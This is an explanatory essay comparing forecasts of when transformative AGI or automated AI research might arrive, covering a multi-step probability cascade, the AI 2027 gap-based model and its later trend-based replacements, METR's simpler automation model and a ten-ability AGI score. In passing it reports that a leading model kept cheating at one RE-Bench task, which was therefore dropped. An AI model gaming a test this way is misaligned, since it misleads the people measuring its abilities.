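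The probabilities of the three hardware steps multiply to 4.4%. For robots, the paper assumes that each would last about 20,000 hours and that $10 of the $25 an hour could go towards it, so each could cost up to $200,000. Doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year. For chips, the paper considers seven equally likely levels of demand, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion. The chance that industry could meet demand ranges from almost certain at the lowest level to almost zero at the highest, and averages 46% with power plants included.

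The probabilities of the remaining five steps multiply to 38%. The estimate for war is the best documented. The authors gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, most likely over Taiwan, where the leading AI chips are made, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Together, these give a 30% chance that war causes AGI to miss the deadline. The authors' figures for regulation and for delay caused by AI are openly guesses.

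Grouping the steps turns the cascade into a conditional forecast. If researchers solved both research problems, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would rise only from 0.4% to 1.7%, because the hardware and political steps would remain. Patel, by contrast, thinks solving continual learning would come close to being enough. Part of the difference comes from the $25 limit and the robots, which aren't part of Patel's question about office work.

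### Where the 16% comes from

The running-cost step lowers the product the most, and it is only partly about hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how much computing AGI needs from the human brain, which they considered the best available guide. Ajeya Cotra had put the brain at about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, and Joseph Carlsmith's estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose 10²⁰ to 10²¹. They included a factor of about a thousand because researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of one biological neuron. They included another factor of a hundred because a neuron fires about once a second but, in their view, computes whether to fire about a hundred times a second.

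The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and the authors assumed it rents for $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain's computing power would therefore take between 100,000 and a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Allowing for the other costs of AGI labour, they concluded that the cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

They gave chips a 50% chance of becoming about ten times cheaper for the same computing, a 40% chance of about a hundred times, an 8% chance of more than that and a 2% chance of no improvement. They had little idea how much computing AGI would need relative to the brain, so they gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more. Each combination of chip improvement and computing need has a probability and a cost per hour. The combinations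 that clearly cost less than $25 add up to 15.6%, which they report as about 16%.

This number is sensitive to the exact cost limit. Four of the fifty cases come out at almost exactly $25, and the paper counts them as too expensive. A slightly higher limit would have included them, adding 9.8 percentage points and raising the step's probability to about 25%.

In almost all of the successful cases, AGI also runs on a thousandth of a brain's computing or less. The estimate's authors were more than 99% sure that if AGI this cheap existed by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computing than a brain. The step therefore depends mainly on a research problem, the efficiency of algorithms, but its probability comes from an even spread over ten levels rather than from evidence about algorithms. The whole spread shifts with the estimate of the brain's computing, and one of the authors later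 calculated that lowering that estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability.

Counting running cost as a research problem also changes the conditional forecast, to a 10.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 given the algorithms, fast learning and low running cost.

### Objections and the authors' replies

Several critics doubted that every step was necessary. One was the reader who thought that human-like learning would be enough and that thousands of copies could practise at once. The authors replied that there would be time if such an AI existed now, but an AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every job. They also thought that copies would help less where practice happens in the real world, as with self-driving cars, whose makers had to send out whole fleets to collect data. The reply is reasonable,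 but it means that the chance of learning in time depends heavily on when the algorithms arrive, which a single figure of 40% doesn't show.

The same critic objected that how much progress one step requires depends on progress in the others. Very capable AI could do useful physical work with existing robots, while weak AI would need much better ones. Efficient algorithms need fewer chips. The critic compared multiplying the steps to a mistake in estimating whether the sum of five random quantities will be above its average. The chance is one half, but someone who required each quantity to be above its own average would answer one in 32.

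The authors replied that their probabilities were conditional and that they had considered a wide range of computing needs. But conditional probabilities don't answer this objection. They correctly give the chance that every quantity meets its own threshold, when transformative AGI may need only a good enough combination. The authors allow for such trade-offs within the running-cost step, where cheap chips can make up for inefficient algorithms, but much less between steps.

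Another complaint was that the list includes events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. A critic suggested three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by a superintelligent but expensive AI, and an economic boom that increases investment in the field. If each has a 5% chance of making transformative AGI arrive by 2043 when it otherwise wouldn't, the chance that at least one does so is 14.3%, and the total forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14.5%. Even at 1% each, the total would be 3.3%.

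One author conceded that the paper gave these cases no explicit probability and that giving one would be very reasonable. The 5% is still generous, because if the paper is right about the other steps, in most futures AGI misses the deadline by decades, and a race or a boom would have to make up all of that time.

Critics also found places where the probabilities were not fully conditional. The war step comes after a step that assumes industry will hugely expand chip production. Much of that production would presumably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage, but the paper bases its estimate largely on the present concentration of factories in Taiwan. One author called this a great criticism and said that the figure might be too pessimistic. The paper does adjust other steps for earlier ones, sometimes downwards. It argues that visible progress towards AGI would make regulation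 and war more likely, since governments would fear for jobs and for their own power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls the general problem the multiple stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. Yudkowsky objects that people can make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including outcomes that later happen, and that they often overlook alternatives that make some stages unnecessary.

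Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss a well-known 2015 forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six hurdles at 50% each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his chance of clearing the sixth is higher than 50%. If the six chances had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the product would have been 14%.

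The authors admitted that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their main defence was that the same framework gives 41% for 2100, which shows that the result depends on the deadline as well as the number of steps. The 2100 result doesn't show that the probabilities for 2043 are right, and the later date removes one step and makes another almost certain.

Businesses routinely multiply the share of visitors who click, the share of those who register and the share of those who pay, and they can measure each share on thousands of customers. Defenders of the method can also cite this practice, but nobody has a record of how often algorithms for AGI arrive within twenty years.

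### The product with a critic's numbers

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" invited readers to supply their own probabilities for the steps and predicted that they would find it hard to get a combined probability above 10%. Few critics supplied a full set, because many rejected the steps as defined. One critic, who assessed four of the steps, thought that the necessary algorithms probably existed already, that AI already learned faster than people in the relevant sense, that GPT-4 cost much less than $25 an hour for comparable writing, and that the world probably had enough chip-making capacity for AGI by 2043.

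Turning "probably" into 90% for each of these steps, and keeping the authors' figures for everything else, gives the following results:

| Assumptions | Transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| The authors' probabilities | 0.4% |
| The same, but running costs are certain to fall below $25 | 2.5% |
| Algorithms, learning, running cost and chips at 90% each | 15% |
| The same four at 90%, and robots not needed | 25% |

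Changing even the most disputed step alone has little effect on the forecast, but changing four together multiplies it by 37. Someone who is optimistic about AI research is likely to be optimistic about all four, since better algorithms would speed up learning, lower running costs and reduce the demand for chips. The framework can thus produce forecasts within the judges' original range, and the low answer comes mostly from the paper's estimates for these four steps.

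### The steps in late 2026

The deadline is still sixteen years away, so no step has definitively failed, but the reasons given for the probabilities can already be checked against events.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gave a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms would be invented by 2043. That now looks low, because the evidence behind it has weakened. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, although radiologists still have their jobs. The paper described general-purpose language models as impressive but "woefully unreliable". Such models have since reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved long-open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But nobody has shown that present methods extend to nearly all jobs, so the paper's claim that something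 fundamental is missing remains untested.

One author has said they would leave their AGI forecast unchanged if driverless taxis were common across the United States by 2030 but still rare elsewhere. They would raise it a great deal if the cars could by then learn new places and road signs quickly enough to spread through every country. If most cars and trucks still need drivers in 2043, that would count strongly against human-level AI at human cost.

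The paper's assumption about learning speed has failed for much of the work that people do at a computer. Companies train models on huge collections of text and code, then have many copies practise in parallel on problems whose answers a program can check. These methods are versions of workarounds that the paper listed but considered unlikely to be enough. The assumption is still untested for work with slow or expensive feedback, such as managing a company or teaching children to swim, two of the paper's hard cases. It has held for learning on the job, the weakness that Patel emphasises.

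The cost of an hour's work is harder to check, because an hour of computing isn't an hour of human-equivalent work. A model that writes 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second produces 180,000 in an hour. At $25 per million tokens, which is within the range companies charged for leading models in 2025, those tokens cost $4.50. The full bill can be several times higher, because the customer also pays for the text the model reads, for failed attempts and for people to check the results. Even so, AI already does some skilled work for less than $25 an hour.

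By the paper's figures, $25 an hour in 2023 bought at most a ten-thousandth of a brain's computing, and chips have not become ten thousand times cheaper since. Any task that AI does for $25 an hour or less therefore needs far less computing than the paper's figure for a whole brain. The paper gave only a 20% chance that AGI would need a thousandth of a brain's computing or less, but AI already does many tasks with that little. It is unknown whether one system can do nearly all tasks within the same limit.

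Chip production has also grown faster than they expected. They described growth of 50% a year in Nvidia's data-centre revenue as "blistering". From about $16 billion a year in early 2023, that rate would have brought revenue to roughly $36 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. The actual figure was about $115 billion. Revenue overstates the growth in the number of chips because prices also rose, but their central projection now looks too slow for these years. They were right that physical supply would matter, and Hassabis still called computing power the biggest bottleneck in April 2026.

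The robot step is almost entirely untested. No company makes close to the tens of millions of humanoid robots a year that the forecast requires, and none has shown one that can do most manual jobs.

War, pandemics and depression have not stopped AI development so far, but less than a fifth of the twenty-year forecast period has passed. If the 30% risk of a fatal delay from war were spread evenly over that period, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the chance of avoiding such a delay only from 70% to about 75%.

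Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' largest assumption, that AI would do little to speed up its own development before transformative AGI arrived, is not on their list of steps. One of them and their most persistent critic agreed that this was their main point of disagreement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that steam engines had made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers had helped to design better computers, without a sudden jump in either case. They also argued that research was short of money and chips rather than clever people, so a machine as clever and as expensive as a person would change little.

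AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build it, but it is unclear how much this speeds up research overall. If the speedup is substantial, the algorithms, the learning methods and the lower running costs would all come sooner, and perhaps the robots would too. A cascade includes this effect only if the forecaster raises each of those probabilities by hand.

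## Adding up the time needed to close named gaps

The forecast published with *AI 2027* includes this effect in its calculation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional AI company that automates its own research during 2027. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written with the professional forecasting firm FutureSearch, estimates when such automation might begin. It starts from a benchmark, or standard test, that AI systems were getting close to mastering. It then lists the differences, or gaps, between an AI that has mastered the benchmark and the AI whose arrival it forecasts, estimates how many months each gap will take to close, and adds up the months.

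The target is a superhuman coder, a stage before AGI. A company that had one could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman coder doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running, and it may be useless at law or nursing. In the AI 2027 story, superintelligence follows about a year later, but that step comes from a separate forecast.

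### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One task is to make a piece of code run faster, and another is to train a small language model to answer questions. The median human score is 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the best AI scored about 0.6 by making many attempts and keeping the best. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks, one because an AI could succeed by luck and the other because the leading model kept cheating at it.

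The forecasters count RE-Bench as saturated, meaning that it has little left to measure, when an AI averages 1.5 at no more than human cost. They thought the very best human would score about 1.5 in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then used their judgement to widen the range around that date. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave a much narrower one that ended in November 2026.

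Seven milestones follow saturation, each defined as the previous one plus something harder. An AI can't reach a later milestone before an earlier one, so forecasters can add up the times between them. The table gives each forecaster's median, in months of progress at the pace of 2024.

| Gap | What the AI must now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
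| Engineering complexity | The same, across files of more than 500,000 lines in total | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same, from a vague description and without the tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same, on several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The same, on the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same, with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
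| Other gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR put the horizon of the best public model of early 2025 at 15 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland's middle estimates are that an AI that had saturated RE-Bench would have a horizon of a little under three hours, that the milestone would need about 90 hours, and that each doubling would take three months. Closing the gap would therefore take five doublings, or 15 months. The full simulation, in which the doublings can also speed up or slow down, gives 18 months.

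The estimates for most of the other gaps rest on much less evidence. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that losing repeated scored attempts would set an AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because working without any clear measure of success is harder still, and then by 10% to 50%, because the earlier milestones would have dealt with most of the difficulty. A language model combined the three ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, and he kept the result because it seemed about right.

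Jurkovic had some data for the same gap. He measured how much later AIs reached a given success rate on METR's messier tasks than on its tidy ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks of under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. He still chose a median of three months because he expected an AI that could finish very long projects to have closed much of the gap already.

The last row, the model's remainder, adds months for unnamed obstacles, whereas a cascade would multiply by a probability to account for them. The remainder makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's, but the data don't determine these shares.

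### Why the medians can't simply be added

The sums in the table's bottom row are too low to be medians for the total time. Lifland and Jurkovic model the time needed to close most gaps with log-normal distributions, which have a long upper tail. For engineering complexity, Lifland gives a median of three months and a range of half a month to 18 months. That gap could close at most three months earlier than the median, but it could close much more than three months later.

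Suppose each of two gaps is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months to close. Each has a median of 3 months, and the two medians add up to 6. But the nine possible combinations give totals of 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months, so the median total is 10. With several gaps, at least one is likely to overrun badly, which is enough to make the total long.

The effect is weaker when gaps overrun together. If the two gaps in the example always took the same time as each other, the total would be 2, 6 or 18 months, with a median of 6. This correlation lowers the median but raises the chance of the worst case, 18 months, from one in nine to one in three. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7 because they thought that if one ability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. A rough calculation with that correlation, treating all seven of Lifland's gaps as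 log-normal, gives a median of about 50 months for his total instead of 42.5.

### From months of progress to dates

These are months at the 2024 pace, and the forecasters expected the pace to change. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times. The simulation raises the speed gradually as the AI works through the gaps. Only algorithmic progress speeds up. It accounted for half of AI progress in 2024, and more computing power accounted for the other half, so Lifland's 8.5 means an overall pace of 4.75 times that of 2024 by the time the gaps are closed.

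Other adjustments are smaller. The forecasters assume that computing power grows half as fast from 2029, because companies can't keep raising their spending so quickly, and that the human contribution to research also slows. They subtract up to about six months because companies have better models internally than the ones they release. They also assume no war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | Median from the model | 80% interval | Median after outside considerations |
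|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | December 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | January 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2033 |

If RE-Bench had been saturated in mid-2026, another 42.5 months at the old pace would have led to January 2030. Lifland's median was a year earlier, even though the skew pushes the total up, so the expected speed-up has a large effect on the forecast. In every version, 2027 was among the most likely single years, even where the median was later, because a distribution with a long upper tail peaks well before its median. The story's year was close to Kokotajlo's own median when work on the story began in 2024. It did not come from the model, which was added later, mainly to explain the forecasters' reasoning.

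Lifland revised the model a month after publication. His median moved to March 2030, with an 80% interval from February 2026 to 2095. The largest change was to account better for diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance tends to need more research than the last. This made a difference of eight months.

### Why FutureSearch expected longer gaps

Schwarz, one of FutureSearch's forecasters, accepted the method and roughly agreed with Lifland about when RE-Bench would be saturated. His team even expected a shorter time-horizon gap than Lifland did. They disagreed about what came afterwards, and the model shows which gaps caused the disagreement.

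Feedback loops had the largest effect. Companies train models on work that a program or a person can check, and Schwarz doubted that skill at such work would carry over to tasks with no quick check. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers might need about as long to produce an example of it or to verify an AI's answer. He also thought that changing 20,000 lines in a huge codebase was a different kind of work from making small changes, so nobody could extrapolate from one to the other. FutureSearch expected the cost of AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland relied on a median trend of fiftyfold and on even faster falls in some tests. Schwarz's main candidate for unforeseen trouble was communication, since a team of agents has to agree on an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

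Schwarz's argument about six-month tasks holds only if an AI must train on tasks as long as those it will do. Lifland expected planning and error-correction learned on shorter tasks to carry over to longer ones. In 2025, neither had measurements that could settle the question. A reader who agrees with Schwarz only about feedback loops can change that one number and rerun the simulation.

### Mistakes and arbitrary curves

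In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in how their code increased the speed of research. Suppose AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. They had meant the extra speed, 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, to grow by a constant factor, which would make algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast halfway through. The code applied the constant factor to the whole multiplier instead, which made it 3.06 times as fast. Computing power still supplied half of progress, so the overall pace at that point was about 2.0 instead of about 1.4. The error made the median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder about nine months too early.

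They also found a mistake in Lifland's reasoning about cost and speed. Applied correctly, his method would have given 0.7 years from one dataset and 1.9 years from the other, instead of the 6.9 months he used.

A computational physicist who worked through the code in mid-2025 had a more basic objection, that the model's structure had little empirical support. The main target was the assumption, to which Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

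T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. However large n becomes, this total stays below 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028, whatever it was at the start. Another reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

That test used a simpler companion model, which has no list of gaps and instead extends the time horizon until it is long enough. The same curve enters the gap model only through the first row of the table, so problems with the curve affect that model less. The critic also showed that the forecasts for RE-Bench were hard to reconcile with the time-horizon trend.

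Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500, corrected several points and conceded that RE-Bench perhaps no longer belonged in the model, but they kept the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI that can do a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a thousand-year one, whereas going from a one-day project to a ten-day one requires many. They also said that the data needed to validate every part of such a model do not exist, but that theirs was still the least bad forecast available. Lifland agreed with another reader that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the model. That seems right, and it is as much a reason to distrust the late dates as the early ones. The model carefully combines guesses, and the page now carries a notice that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

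### Gaps are what nobody has measured

Another criticism, which would apply even if every curve were well chosen, came from a commenter who used language models for programming at work and was replying to an early outline of the method. AI companies improve whatever they can measure, so once somebody finds a good measure of an ability, it becomes a benchmark and companies train for it. An ability stays on the list of gaps only because nobody has a good measure of it, so by definition it has no trend line. A forecaster who uses benchmarks to estimate how fast it will improve is extrapolating from the abilities that improve fastest.

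As evidence, the commenter cited the best AI models of early 2025. They would have beaten the commenter in a programming contest but could not do the commenter's job for even an hour without constant help. A person with the same test scores could have done the job easily. The models lacked something hard to name, perhaps taste or a sense of what matters in a messy situation.

Lifland had noticed the same pattern. Explaining his estimate for feedback loops, he wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the practical effects were smaller than he expected. He and Jurkovic also acknowledged that no existing benchmark could show when an AI had crossed one of their later gaps. The milestones are observable in principle, but in 2025 forecasters could not yet use them to resolve predictions.

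The argument shows that estimates based on benchmarks are probably too short, but not by how much. Jurkovic tried to measure the difference by comparing tidy and messy tasks, and found a lag of months rather than decades. Coding agents also became far more useful in ordinary work over the following year, so some of what the commenter could not name did improve.

Another commenter thought the list omitted the invention of new kinds of AI, which RE-Bench does not test. If AGI needs new concepts, automating the engineering might leave the slowest part of research to people. A defender of the method replied that cheap, fast experiments should produce new concepts sooner too, but accepted that the forecast is weaker if nearly all important progress comes from such breakthroughs.

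### Replacing the gaps with trends

In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, now working as the AI Futures Project, replaced the gap model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has no list of gaps. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by the improvement in algorithms, and estimates how much of it full coding automation will need. At first, this estimate was based on the time horizon alone. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less along the way.

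The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. The model's equivalent of AGI comes later, when an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, so ten doublings would take 40 months instead of 55. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, that change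 shortens the forecast by about six months.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Lifland named the two biggest weaknesses of the time horizon as an input: people disagree wildly about how long a horizon full automation requires, and it is very hard to say how sharply the trend will bend upwards. But he had raised his probability that it would bend upwards from 45% to about 90%, mainly because he expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. At the time of the episode, the latest AI had a 50% time horizon of about 14 hours, and METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models.

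The group therefore added two more trends in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that the extra speed, which is the factor minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at full automation at 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

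The starting value is in dispute. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may flatter their own product, reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the simple calculation gives these results:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Months until it reaches 20 | Date |
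|---|---|---|
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2, his estimate | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4, the Anthropic survey | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

The finishing value matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. By contrast, when the finishing value was a time horizon, Lifland's 80% range for it once ran from one month to 1,200 years.

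The remaining trend is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities. Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to the target. One reader of the AI Futures Project update pointed out that much AI revenue comes from trial projects and from deals financed by suppliers, and could keep rising while capabilities stood still. Another questioned the use of uplift, because an engineer who works 20 times as fast with AI is still needed if the AI achieves nothing alone. The reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift indicates how much remains. That is plausible for most of the range, but the last few tasks that need a person could persist for a long time at a very high uplift.

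All three trends gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. A reader of the model's website quoted a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder from the uplift trend, and Kokotajlo's overall median of November 2028 for the milestone closest to AGI. Brendan Halstead, a newer team member, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030. All these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

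### Comparing events with the story

Another way to forecast is to measure how quickly events are following the AI 2027 story and stretch its remaining dates to match. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the story's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The method assumes that the order of events in the story is right, and some of it already looks wrong, since China has not merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the story.

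The newest forecast is even earlier. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the story. In August, this measure was among those furthest behind the story, so the two findings contradict each other less than they seem to.

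All of the update's authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their change of view also depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range, and at the low end much of the apparent lead over the story would disappear.

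### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and relied too much on the time horizon. Kwa could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 by changing only the parameter for how much harder each successive doubling gets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model doesn't use time horizons, and it outputs the share of AI research and development that AI has automated.

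The automated share of the work, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining work and limit the pace, so automation multiplies the effect of their labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work doubles that effect, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The extra effective labour improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute and automates more work, though diminishing returns slow this cycle.

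Kwa assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a 500,000-fold increase in effective compute if capability turns into automation at a rate in the middle of the model's range. Computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase takes about five years. The simulation also includes the speed-up from automation and slower growth in computing power after 2029, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

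Kwa made several assumptions that push the date later, including that AI never automates quite everything, and concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it. That is a strong claim for a model that took about 15 hours to build. Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates and notes that nobody can test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated so little before 2025. The S-shaped curve also assumes that each increase in capability automates a steady share of the remaining work. If the last tenth of the work needs an ability that current methods don't provide, the curve would not show this in advance.

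### What a list of problems adds

If vague instructions hold AI back, engineers already gain less from it, and the measured uplift is lower. A forecaster who uses uplift therefore does not have to guess how many months it will take an AI to cope with such instructions. The same is true of obstacles nobody has named, provided they affect today's work. The forecaster can also update every few months from new data, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic had little or no data on most of the seven gaps.

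But some of the gaps are still in the forecast, where they are harder to see. In the companion model, which doesn't list gaps, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, mostly to allow for poor feedback and the other ways in which real work is harder than a test. This adds more than four doublings, or about 19 months at the rate he assumed. A critic who disagrees about feedback has no separate number to change. Lifland preferred the gap model in 2025 for this reason.

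Disagreements have also become harder to trace to particular problems. The gap table shows that feedback loops were the largest reason FutureSearch's total exceeded Lifland's. But when Lifland explained on the AI Futures Project blog why he expected the Automated Coder later than Kokotajlo did, he guessed that the biggest difference outside the model's parameters was a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was leading. Further research on any particular problem would not obviously bring their forecasts closer.

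Forecasters also cannot use a trend in uplift to answer conditional questions, such as how likely AGI is within five years of solving continual learning, because the trend does not include continual learning. They still consider such problems when they adjust the model's output by hand. In August 2026 Lifland moved his dates later to allow for a possible shortage of training data and for unknown mistakes in the model. He had made a similar allowance in 2025, when he chose 2030 over the model's December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. Halstead worried that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill, and delay automated coding just as the trend seemed about to reach it.

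## Scoring what current models lack, and the case of continual learning

Finding out how close current AI is to continual learning, or to any other named ability, requires testing each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out such tests and combines the results into an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI by the ten-ability definition that Khoja and Hiscott use. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who studies human intelligence.

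### Ten abilities at ten points each

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived it from a century of data on which mental skills tend to go together in people, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability 10 points because they did not know which ones matter most in an AI. They saw no guarantee that a reasoning test would predict an AI's performance on many other tasks, as it does for people.

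| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind during a task) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage (keeping what one has newly learned) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing them) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
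| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Each ability is divided into smaller tests. Four of the points for reasoning, for instance, depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that involve completing a visual pattern. A model takes the test twice, once with pictures and once with the puzzles described in words. Each time, it earns nothing if it does worse than the median person, one point if it does better, and two if it reaches the top tenth. A model also earns a point for working memory if it can watch a film of up to three hours and answer simple questions about it.

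The tests for long-term memory storage must take place in a new session, with outside tools such as internet search turned off. In one, the AI meets several fictional people and has to recall their hobbies after 48 hours' worth of other experience. In another, a user asks it to sign off emails in a certain way, and the grader checks whether it still does so without a reminder after a week's worth of experience. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

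Most of the test is a list of tasks with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade it. That makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it means two careful graders could differ by several points. The scale stops at the level of a proficient adult. The mathematics tests end with university calculus, so a model that proves new theorems would score no higher on them than GPT-5 did.

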